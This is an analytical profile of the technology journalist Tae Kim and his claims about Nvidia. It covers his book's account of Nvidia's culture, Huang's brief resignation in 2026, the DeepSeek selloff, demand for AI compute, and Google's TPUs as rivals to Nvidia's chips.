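# Tae Kim on Nvidia, AI Computing and Chip Exports to China

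## Tae Kim's career and his history of Nvidia

Tae Kim is an American technology journalist and the author of *The Nvidia Way* (December 2024), a history of the company that dominates the market for AI chips. He was a senior writer at Barron's, an American magazine for investors, before going independent, and has published the newsletter "Key Context" on Substack since February 2026. Jensen Huang and two fellow engineers founded Nvidia in 1993, and for most of its history the company was known mainly to people who play computer games. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

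Kim writes about that growth for people who want to invest in it. He has taken public positions on how long demand for AI chips will last, whether rivals can take Nvidia's business, and what US limits on sales to China achieve. Readers can now check many of these positions against later events.

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs for games, where a computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second and can treat each one more or less separately. The main processor of an ordinary PC has a handful of cores and works largely one step at a time, whereas a GPU has thousands of simpler cores. AI models mostly multiply very large tables of numbers, and this work can be divided among the cores about as well as the work of colouring pixels can.

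CUDA, launched in 2006, is the software platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for general computing. It works only with Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that has spent years writing programs in CUDA has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia even when another company offers a decent chip for less.

Training builds an AI model by processing huge quantities of text or images and adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, so its cost rises with the number of users and questions. Both use AI compute, or computing capacity, which the industry often measures in gigawatts of data-centre power.

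Much of that capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Their spending on buildings and chips is capital spending (capex), or spending on long-lived assets. They spread the cost over several years in their accounts, but Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers. Nvidia's future sales therefore depend largely on what a few very rich customers decide to build.

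### From hedge fund to newsletter

Kim came to journalism from finance. He earned a history degree at Brown University, then worked in management consulting and as an analyst at a technology hedge fund. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Walt Hickey, he said he had moved into media about ten years earlier, first at Yahoo Finance, then at CNBC and Barron's. He later became a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion before returning to Barron's. He had also been building his own gaming PCs with Nvidia cards since the 1990s.

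"Key Context" earns its money from subscriptions. Paying readers get one to three posts a week, interviews with chief executives, a chat room shared with professional investors, and five to ten "bull/bear calls" a year, explicit judgements that a share will rise or fall. Kim's launch post, *Tae's New Substack Launches TODAY*, offered the first 2,000 annual subscribers a price 60% below the monthly rate. In *About Tae*, Kim states that he owns no individual US technology shares, single-company funds or stakes in private technology start-ups, though he may hold diversified funds that include technology. He also pays for his own travel to industry conferences. His rule on holdings is stricter than many newsletter writers set themselves. As worded, it does not cover foreign companies, a sizeable gap because the industry's most important manufacturer, TSMC, is Taiwanese.

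Share ownership is probably a smaller worry than Kim's dependence on access to executives and on readers who have bought the shares he writes about. He lists Huang and the heads of AMD, Arm, Dell and several other companies in the industry among the people he has interviewed, and a writer who wants the next interview has some reason to be gentle. One testimonial on his page comes from a reader who made more than $56,500 in two months on his AI stock ideas, and another from someone whose Nvidia profits go to charity. Such readers are happy to hear that Nvidia is cheap. None of this makes Kim wrong, but his favourable judgements on Nvidia need outside evidence, and his unfavourable ones deserve a little extra weight because they risk displeasing his sources and readers.

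By his own account, Kim warned investors in 2022 about Nvidia's weak fundamentals before its shares fell 50%. He pointed to rising inventories and to a planned change at Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Ethereum's miners earned new coins by running GPUs day and night. Its move to a system called proof of stake would end mining, which would remove a group of GPU buyers and push their used cards onto the market.

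Both parts of the reasoning proved correct. In August 2022 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, below its forecast of $8.1 billion, and took charges of about $1.3 billion, largely for chips it no longer expected to sell. Ethereum made its switch that September. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value between January and October.

How much credit Kim deserves for the size of the fall is harder to judge, because his account doesn't give the month of the warning and most technology shares fell that year as interest rates rose. But he named a specific mechanism and was right about it, which is better evidence of his judgement than the percentage. His warning was also only about one bad year. The shares had passed their old peak by the end of May 2023, so a reader who sold on his advice and stayed out did badly.

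According to the same page, he recognized the rise of Nvidia's rival AMD early and was right about the DeepSeek panic of 2025, and all six of his annual lists of stock ideas "soundly crushed the stock market". The page lists no failed calls, though any analyst with a decade of published opinions has some, so it is best read as advertising.

### The argument of The Nvidia Way

Kim argues that Nvidia succeeded because of the work culture that Huang and his co-founders built. "I found the defining characteristic wasn't the technology or innovation," he told the radio programme Marketplace, whose *To understand Nvidia, take a look at its CEO and culture* (2024) includes an extract from the book. He told Hickey that this culture consists of extreme hours, quick and generous rewards for talent, and fast decisions. Huang personally sets the example by working those hours, awards share bonuses on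 the spot to people he thinks are promising, and attends the meetings where decisions are made.

The flat hierarchy is the clearest example. Huang has had around sixty direct reports, where most chief executives have perhaps ten, and he avoids private meetings with them. Kim told Hickey that a typical decision at Nvidia is made in one meeting, where Huang and perhaps twenty people argue, reach a conclusion and leave to carry it out. He contrasted this with friends at Google who need five sign-offs. With fewer layers, information reaches Huang less polished and middle managers cannot hold up decisions, but a great deal has to pass through him.

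Huang criticises people in front of their colleagues because, according to the book, he wants everyone in the room to learn from a mistake, not only the person who made it. He asks his staff whether they are optimising for the company's decisions or for somebody's feelings. In a related habit called "speed of light", managers measure a schedule against the shortest time that physics would allow, instead of against last year's schedule or a competitor's.

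In the extract, Kim is frank about what this was like for employees. Geoff Ribar, who became finance chief in 1997, learned that the first person Huang met in the morning got the "first blast" of whatever he had been brooding on overnight. People in marketing worked sixty to eighty hours a week. When Huang greeted an engineer at a urinal, the engineer answered "not much", then panicked and listed twenty things he was working on. Kim writes that fear and anxiety became Huang's favourite motivational tools, and that Huang opened monthly meetings by saying, "We're thirty days from going out of business."

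Kim based his history on more than 100 interviews, including with Huang and the other two founders, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem. He did the work in about a year. He found early employees through LinkedIn and through one another, and some spoke with him for four or five hours. He says that he checked every key event with several sources, and that early senior staff he had not interviewed have since told him he got the story right.

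This is a strong base for establishing who did what in 1997, but a weaker one for explaining why Nvidia succeeded. Kim told Hickey that the company's veterans were excited that somebody was finally writing the book, and many of them must have grown rich on the shares. People in that position are likely to remember the weekends in the office as necessary to the company's success. To judge whether the long hours and shouting caused that success, one would want equally detailed accounts from companies that had the same habits and failed, which a history of one successful company cannot provide.

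Kim prints praise for the book from well-informed people. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, calls it essential reading on the rise of AI; the business writer Morgan Housel calls it definitive; and the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, calls it excellent. Authors and publishers collect such endorsements to sell books, and two of these endorsers have other links to Kim. Burry pays for "Key Context", and Kim's page recommends Burry's and Miller's newsletters. An anonymous reader gave a sharper response in a comment under Hickey's interview, saying that so much of the story depended on Huang's vision and drive that one had to ask what would happen when he was gone.

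### CUDA, and how much of it was luck

CUDA is the book's best evidence for Huang's judgement. Before CUDA, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip for their calculations had to rewrite the problem as instructions for drawing an image. Ian Buck had worked on a way round this as a student at Stanford. He joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the creation of CUDA, which let people program the chip in a language close to ordinary C.

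Huang then made the expensive decision to put the necessary circuits into all of Nvidia's GPUs, including the cards that teenagers bought for games, instead of selling the new ability as a special product for laboratories. Programmers write for machines that many people own, and now every gamer's PC could run CUDA, as could the PC of any student with a few hundred dollars to spend.

Gamers, however, were not paying for it. Each chip carried circuits that most buyers never used, and the cost of those circuits reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Kim told Hickey that Wall Street was "all over" Huang about it and that CUDA did not really take off for five or ten years. According to Nvidia's annual reports, gross margin fell from 45.6% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2008 to 35.4% two years later. CUDA does not explain the whole drop, because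 the financial crisis hit in the same period and Nvidia had to set aside about $200 million in 2008 for faulty laptop chips. Huang still kept the circuits throughout this period, although removing them would have been an easy way to save money.

The return came from a use Nvidia had not planned for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network to recognise what was in a photograph. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The training took five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. Their network, AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet contest, in which a program gets five guesses at the subject of each picture. It failed to identify 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers in the field had mostly been refining other methods, but within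 a couple of years nearly all of them had switched to neural networks on GPUs, which in practice meant using CUDA.

Huang had the company follow them. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of ready-made routines for neural networks, so that researchers no longer had to write their own. In 2019 it agreed to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion. Kim points to the announcement, in which Huang predicted that AI work would spread over tens of thousands of connected servers. The Hopper generation of GPUs had circuits for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Kim says it came out a month before ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Huang afterwards cut the time between new AI chips from two years to one. He had used the same tactic in the 1990s, when Nvidia brought out new graphics chips every six months while its rivals took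 eighteen.

Huang saw early that chips would have to do more of their work in parallel, and he was prepared to lose money on that belief for years, but he did not foresee which use would make it profitable. Kim more or less concedes this in his favourite comparison, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, who posted DVDs to customers while he waited for the internet to become fast enough for films. Kim says Nvidia's people don't know when a market will take off, but they are prepared when it does. That takes skill, but the same description fits many patient companies whose market never arrived and whose histories nobody writes.

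The book is franker about luck in the early years. Nvidia's first two chip designs, the NV1 and NV2, were disasters, and the third, the RIVA 128, succeeded with only months to spare. Nvidia "had gotten lucky twice before", Kim writes in the extract. By his count, about a hundred companies entered 3D graphics and only one survived as an independent business. After so many failures, the survivor is likely to look wise in hindsight, even if it was partly lucky.

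But it is hard to attribute Nvidia's success to a single piece of luck when several separate bets succeeded, including programmable graphics, CUDA, ray tracing (realistic lighting in games, ten years in development) and Mellanox. That list leaves out the failures, though. Kim faults Intel for missing the mobile market and for buying start-ups and closing them. Nvidia also tried to make phone chips, and it bought the modem maker Icera for $367 million in 2011 and wound it down four years later. The fairest reading is that Huang's persistence put Nvidia in a position that almost no other company was in, and that it was then lucky that AlexNet came along.

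### Nvidia without Huang, for eleven days

Kim's history ties Nvidia so closely to Jensen Huang that it implies a prediction about what would happen if he left. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would stand in for him. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, that he resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower that day but had recovered most of the loss by noon, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

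Many people drew the conclusion that a reader could draw from the book, that Nvidia depends heavily on Huang. "Jensen is Nvidia," said Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, which halved its target for the share price to $200. Cameron (2026), in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*, quoted the Columbia law professor John Coffee, who said Huang had seemingly refused on purpose to create a number two. Coffee was describing the same flat hierarchy that Kim admires.

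Within hours of the announcement, Kim published *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?* (2026). He noted that many people were citing his book as saying that Nvidia would be lost without Huang, but wrote that his views "have evolved in the years since I wrote those passages". He now thought that the company had many capable people who do the actual work, and that it could thrive under a new chief executive if the board chose the right one. He added that Huang's resignation would not make demand for AI compute disappear.

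The change is smaller than it looks, because the book always contained two explanations for Nvidia's strength. One was a culture that could outlive its founder, and the other was Huang's own eye for technology and his presence in every important meeting, which would be lost without him. Kim had emphasized the culture with Marketplace and Huang with Hickey, telling Hickey that Huang was the one person with the knowledge to make the right decisions. In November 2026 he favored the culture. His post doesn't point to an earlier article that set out this view, or name anything he had learned since the book appeared less than two years before, which makes the new view harder to credit. Its timing was also awkward, because his readers' shares were falling that day.

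Kim saw only two acceptable successors. One was Rene Haas, a former Nvidia executive who had since proved himself running a public company, the British chip designer Arm. Kim had heard that former Nvidia employees loved working for Haas. He has also interviewed Haas. The other was Buck, the inventor of CUDA, who now runs Nvidia's business with the hyperscalers. Kim thought it just as important to keep Jonah Alben, who leads GPU engineering.

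These were sensible choices, and others named them too. Cameron put Buck first in a list of five. Norman-Diamond relayed a report that the board had approached Haas (*New candidate emerges to replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, 2026), but the board replied that it had not formally engaged anyone (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Says It Has Not Formally Engaged Candidates After Haas Report*, 2026).

Kim was bolder about Nvidia's shares, which he considered "extremely undervalued" even if new restrictions greatly reduced the 70% revenue growth that the company had forecast for the next year. He wrote that at $160 they were approaching ten times forward earnings, the profit per share expected over the coming year. That implies earnings of roughly $16 a share.

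Five days later, Nvidia reported its first results since Huang's resignation. He was still in charge during the quarter they covered, so the doubled revenue doesn't show how Nvidia performs without him. The forecast for the next quarter is more relevant, and Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that it beat Wall Street's targets. That is consistent with Kim's view of demand. But customers order these chips well in advance, and according to Kim's book, a leader like Huang is valuable because he chooses what to build five or ten years ahead.

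On 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang, after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government" that his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the chairman had said only days earlier that the board did not intend to bring him back. President Trump took credit for the reversal. The board's own investigation and several in Congress continue. In *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the outcome a triumph of "deliberately setting things up to collapse without you", which is about the harshest possible reading of the management style in Kim's book.

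Varghese reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the shares rose by more than 30% on the news. Kim's tip to buy at $160 almost certainly worked, since a buyer at that price would still have been losing money that evening only if the shares had first fallen below about $123. But the rise is poor support for his reasoning. He had argued that the shares were cheap because Nvidia could manage without Huang, and they jumped because Huang was coming back. Some of the jump had other causes. By Mowshowitz's figures, the stock market as a whole gained over three trillion dollars that day, and investors may have been responding to the White House's evident goodwill as much as to Huang's talent. Even so, a rise of that size on Huang's return fits what Kim wrote in 2024 better than what he wrote on 12 November.

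## Two tests of his claim that demand for AI computing will keep growing

Kim's advice in November 2026 to buy Nvidia's shares depended on demand for AI computing growing every year. If it does, the company can probably survive a change of chief executive. Kim already held this view of demand, and two earlier episodes had tested it. In January 2025, a Chinese laboratory seemed to have shown that good models needed far fewer chips. In April 2026, Kim criticised Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for buying too little computing capacity.

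### The DeepSeek selloff

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). No company had ever lost so much in a day. Most people blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had released its V3 model in December and its R1 model on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, and anyone could download and run R1.

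DeepSeek's low training cost frightened investors. The journalist Timothy Lee explained the figures in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*. DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was not obviously better, took around 30 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reduced the computing needed in large part through mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each word. Most of V3's 671 billion internal numbers are therefore unused at any moment.

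If every laboratory could save as much, the hyperscalers had ordered far too many chips and there would soon be a glut of computing capacity. *US exceptionalism has a flipside* (Westbrook, 2025) described how the selling spread to data centres, cable-makers and electricity suppliers.

A year later, in his newsletter's launch post, Kim wrote that he had been "one of the very few writers" to reject the "false narrative" of a glut. The post includes a testimonial from a reader who thanks him for his work at "the DeepSeek moment".

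More people shared his view at the time than he remembers. On the day of the fall, Kahn wrote that DeepSeek might not be the danger to Nvidia that many people assumed. Fortune (2025) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued that same day that cheaper AI could increase demand for computing. Timothy Lee made the same argument within a day or so.

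On 21 February 2025 Kim reported Huang's response, that reasoning models use more computing for each answer. Nolan (2025) also covered the interview and noted that it was with DDN, a business partner of Nvidia. Huang called R1 "impressive" and said the market had misunderstood it, because companies would still need Nvidia's computing power to refine their models. Huang sells the chips, and his interviewer had little reason to press him. Kim later made the broader argument that as models become more capable, people find more uses for them.

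### What cheaper AI does to total spending

Nadella called his argument the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. In a post reprinted in Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025), Nadella predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" in the same way.

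Suppose a company answers a million queries a day at a cost of one cent each, or $10,000 in all. If the cost per query falls by 90%, the same million queries cost $1,000. Total spending gets back to $10,000 when users send ten million queries a day, so it rises only if queries grow more than tenfold. R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than o1, according to the journalist Lovely, and a price cut of that size would need more than 27 times as many queries. (Part of the difference was probably OpenAI's profit margin, and a thinner margin doesn't reduce the number of chips that a query needs.)

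Economists measure the strength of this response as the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies queries by 10 to the power *e*. At an elasticity of 0.8, queries increase 6.3-fold and spending falls by 37%. At 1.2, queries increase almost 16-fold and spending rises by 58%. The paradox holds only when the elasticity is above 1.

Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* objects that demand for AI may not be elastic, since not all goods are like coal in the mid-nineteenth century. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will not want more recipes just because they have become cheaper. Lee still expected demand for AI to be very elastic, because the cost of computing has plunged for sixty years while companies such as Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly. That record is good evidence about demand over decades, but it is less reassuring to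 anyone who has to pay for a data centre in the next three years.

Under Huang's argument, demand for computing can grow even if the number of queries doesn't. If a reasoning model writes twenty times as much text for each answer, and each word takes a tenth of the computing it did before, each answer takes twice as much computing.

### What happened after the selloff

Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. R1 had been out for a week by then, and DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips. Though he said he couldn't prove it, he thought it more plausible that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's products. TSMC's shares fell 12% that Monday, Trump announced the plan later in the day, and no second selloff followed.

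Lee's theory explains TSMC's fall well, but it doesn't easily explain the fall in electricity sellers. The week's delay also has a simpler explanation. Lee's own article reports that over the weekend more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, which passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded on the iPhone. DeepSeek was probably the main cause of the falls.

Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the selloff by early 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling the episode a "massive overreaction". Kim also offers the recovery in share prices as proof that he was right. Capital spending is better proof, because it measures what customers bought, and companies that had discovered they needed fewer chips would have cut their plans. Kim had reported a figure of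 $335 billion for the 2025 capital spending of four hyperscalers. They spent about $410 billion, 22% more, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*.

So Kim was right that no glut was coming in 2025. His reason is less certain, since the hyperscalers might have spent just as much out of fear of one another, regardless of how users responded to lower prices.

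The same fear returned in July 2026, when another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, released a free model called Kimi K3. In *Kimi K3's 2.8T Open Model Exposes the Fragile Economics*, Hawley (2026) asked who would pay for $250 billion of new data centres if a free model could match the paid ones. Huang said on 21 July that the critics had the logic backwards, as Aaron Lee (2026) reported in *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'*. Kim responded eight days later on the technology talk show TBPN, in *RSI Is Closer Than People Think, Per Tae Kim* (2026). He said that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers of a model), that its makers recommended running it on 64 networked GPUs, and that users had overwhelmed Moonshot's servers on the first day.

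This is a fair answer to the fear of a glut, although a model's size alone is a poor guide to how much computing each answer takes, since V3 doesn't use all its parameters at once. But it doesn't answer Hawley, because Nvidia also needs customers who can pay for chips, and a free model that needs many chips can still take away the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic use to buy theirs. Lovely had made a similar point about R1, that it would make it harder for American AI companies to profit.

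### The OpenAI memo and Anthropic's caution

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim published its main figures in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and it planned to reach 30 by 2030. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI told investors it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts towards its target, and an unnamed source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 would come from.

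Kim concluded from this that Sam Altman of OpenAI increasingly looked right, and that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in December that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, with their spending. "Compute is oxygen," Kim wrote, and Anthropic could run out of it. He added that Claude often went down when he used it himself.

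Kim's report doesn't mention that the estimates suited OpenAI, which was describing a competitor to its own investors. The estimates are also less favorable to OpenAI than its summary, which said its lead was "widening". If OpenAI grew at a steady rate from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, it would have about 5.7 at the end of 2027, less than its own estimate for Anthropic. To stay ahead, OpenAI would have to grow at a faster rate in the first two years than in the following three.

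Anthropic did turn out to be short of capacity. It made a deal for computing with Elon Musk's SpaceX and raised the usage limits on its coding agent. The ADIPod episode *Elon vs OpenAI Trial Drama, Billion Token Context Race, Multi-Agent Patterns 2026* then said the shortage was resolved. By September, The Information had counted $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months.

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are the best check on Kim's prediction. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. This is very close to what Kim predicted, because the company had ordered too little computing and had to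 pay extra to buy more at short notice.

But the penalty was small, a loss of about 3% of revenue, and Anthropic's annual rate of sales had more than doubled from the $30 billion it announced in the week of Kim's article. Kim had expected a shortage of capacity to hold back Anthropic's sales, and he thought OpenAI might earn much more as a result. In practice, a company with eager customers could buy the extra capacity it needed. Caution may even have been reasonable, since paying a premium for capacity later is better than risking bankruptcy by ordering too much.

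Kim's contrast between a bold OpenAI and a timid Anthropic has also weakened. In July he told TBPN that Altman regretted having pulled back on computing purchases, so OpenAI had underestimated demand too. Anthropic has given up its caution, and it disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Both changes support Kim's view of demand, but they also leave both companies badly exposed if he is wrong.

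### Agents, shortages and the case for a bubble

Kim expects the shortage to last because of AI agents. An agent uses a model to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and reading the results before it continues. A chatbot answers a question once, whereas an agent may run the model hundreds of times to finish one job.

In March 2026 Kim told TBPN that he had met Ian Buck and dozens of engineers at Meta, Google and Nvidia, and that all of them were seeing shortages of AI compute. Some people were writing bots to grab any rental GPU that came free. That was reporting. His own forecast was that coding, where agents first took off, was "still just early innings", and that companies would soon use agents for customer service, chip design and drug discovery. (He also expected agents to cause a shortage of ordinary processors.)

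One of the hosts reasonably objected that a company can always use more code but doesn't need new financial models all day, so even perfect AI-written ones would add little demand. Kim replied that chatbots could now correctly collect the sales growth of six restaurant chains in a minute or two, a job that used to take him an hour or two. This shows AI becoming useful, but he does the job only once a year, so it adds little demand. The other host made the better point that an agent could gather ten times as much data for the same financial model.

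Others have also found evidence of a shortage. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles*, the analyst Ben Thompson dates the change to December 2025, when coding agents began to complete tasks that took hours. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models process and generate, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) reported that Nvidia's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand the following year.

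In July Kim said Huang had "basically told you" that Nvidia had enough supply to double its revenue every year, and that investors were ignoring this. But a month later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said revenue could double in the next year if supply were not limited.

Kim said in March that he didn't think AI was a bubble, but he conceded that if it was, a glut could arrive in two or three years. He dismissed the worry that chips lose their value quickly. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had said the chips lasted five to six years and still earned almost 95% of the original price. This partly repeats the earlier evidence, because old chips hold their price when new ones are scarce.

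A bubble is possible even during a shortage. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that AI companies inflated demand with huge subsidies they can no longer afford. Selling a product far below cost can create a shortage, which eases when the price goes up. If subsidies caused today's shortage, it is poor evidence of what people will pay for in 2028.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion in total on capital projects in 2026, about 80% more than in 2025, based on the plans listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend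 more cash, including capital spending, than their businesses bring in. Hawley reported that Oracle's credit rating had fallen to one notch above junk by July. Nvidia uses its own money to help AI laboratories and other buyers place orders, according to Martin, so part of the demand for its chips depends on Nvidia itself.

Kim's replies in July were uneven. He cited an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley that running AI models earns profit margins of 60% to 80%, and a letter to shareholders in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended its $200 billion of investment. The letter is weak evidence, because Jassy would be expected to defend his own company's spending. Kim also argued that companies have to use AI or lose to rivals that do. That may well be true, but the same pressure could lead a whole industry to spend too much.

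Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence against a bubble than any of these. The company made an operating profit in one quarter and lost three cents per dollar of revenue in the next, which would not have happened if it sold its product far below cost. OpenAI's position looks weaker, since The Information reported that OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

How long the shortage lasts depends on whether use keeps growing faster than capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Newer chips are particularly good at running agents, and capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI (November 2026) in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*.

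In April Kim cited a fifteenfold annual rise in tokens at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. That is much faster than capacity is growing, but OpenRouter is a single marketplace, and some of its growth must come from winning new customers. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Four quarters at 47% would make it 4.7 times larger, which is about as fast as capacity is growing, though the comparison is rough because revenue and tokens are different measures. The shortage Kim described was real throughout 2026, but his claim that it will last for years is much less certain.

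### Self-improving AI and regulation

In the July interview Kim said that recursive self-improvement was "a lot closer than people think". The term means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and many safety researchers worry that people would lose control of such a process. Kim discussed it as a source of demand, saying that if it happened in the next three, six or nine months, it would use an "insane" amount of computing that investors had not taken into account. His evidence was a blog post by Anthropic, hints from people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and likes from AI researchers on his posts about the subject. Employees of AI companies may know something, but they also have reasons to talk up their work.

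Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed a public letter in which Nvidia defended open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kim found it "very impressive" that Nvidia had united almost the whole technology industry against Anthropic and, as he put it, cornered the company. One of the hosts doubted that Anthropic was cornered. Kim said that Microsoft and Nvidia feared action by the White House or Congress, and that the push for restrictions was coming "under the safety umbrella". His remark in April that Amodei "loves to portray himself as the responsible player" was about Anthropic's spending, not its safety work.

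## Can other chips displace Nvidia's?

Growing demand for AI computing helps Nvidia only if customers keep buying its chips, and several of its biggest customers now design their own. Kim has long thought that investors worry too much about this. In December 2025, while still at Barron's, he told TBPN that investors had found a new reason to sell Nvidia every three to six months while the stock rose tenfold. The false alarms he listed included custom chips and Broadcom, which helps other companies design them.

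### How a custom AI chip differs from a GPU

A company that designs an AI chip for its own workloads can leave out much of what makes a GPU adaptable. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is the most advanced example. Its core is a grid of multipliers called a systolic array, which the newsletter UncoverAlpha describes. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid once, then streams the input data through it. Each multiplier passes its result directly to the next one instead of writing it back to memory. The first TPU's grid was 256 multipliers wide, so it used every input it fetched 256 times. This saves time and electricity, because moving a number to and from memory usually takes far more of both than multiplying it.

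TPUs are also much cheaper to buy. In November 2025 The Economist's *Google challenges Nvidia dominance as AI chips shift* put the cost of a TPU at between a tenth and a half of the cost of an equivalent Nvidia chip. It cited a Bernstein estimate that GPUs account for more than two-thirds of the price of a rack of AI servers. On those figures, even chips at half the price would make the rack about a third cheaper.

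A GPU is the safer purchase for a company that doesn't know what its models will look like in three years, because researchers can try almost any new design on it. Most AI developers already know CUDA. A GPU should also be easier to resell or rent out, since thousands of companies could use it, while a TPU is useful mainly to companies that have adapted their software to it.

### Gemini 3 and the Meta report

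In November 2025 Google launched Gemini 3, which beat its main rivals on most benchmarks. Google had trained it entirely on TPUs. Then The Information reported that Meta was considering TPUs for its own data centres, and Nvidia lost more than $100 billion in market value. *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Nvidia's unusual response, a public post saying it was "delighted by Google's success" but "a generation ahead of the industry".

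A week later Kim said on TBPN that none of this was new. Google had been making TPUs for ten years and had offered them to cloud customers since 2018. That was true, but those customers could only rent the chips. Roytburg pointed out that putting TPUs into other companies' data centres would be a major escalation. Kim also joked that Gemini 3 had been the best model in the world for "a whopping six days". One of the hosts replied that it was overtaken by Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was also turning to TPUs.

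Kim said Amazon and Microsoft would not support a cloud computing rival by buying Google's TPUs, and that Google was guaranteeing the debts of the small cloud companies that had chosen them. Meta might spend a few billion dollars on TPUs in 2027, which he put at less than 1% of Nvidia's expected revenue. His estimate still fits Nvidia's revenue, which is about $463 billion a year at the rate of its latest quarter. One percent of that is $4.6 billion.

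But his list left out the AI laboratories, and one of them, Anthropic, made the TPU a far bigger rival than the list suggested. Anthropic had announced in October that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026 it agreed to take several more gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to *Anthropic Bets Its Future on Google TPUs With Multi-Gigawatt Compute Deal*.

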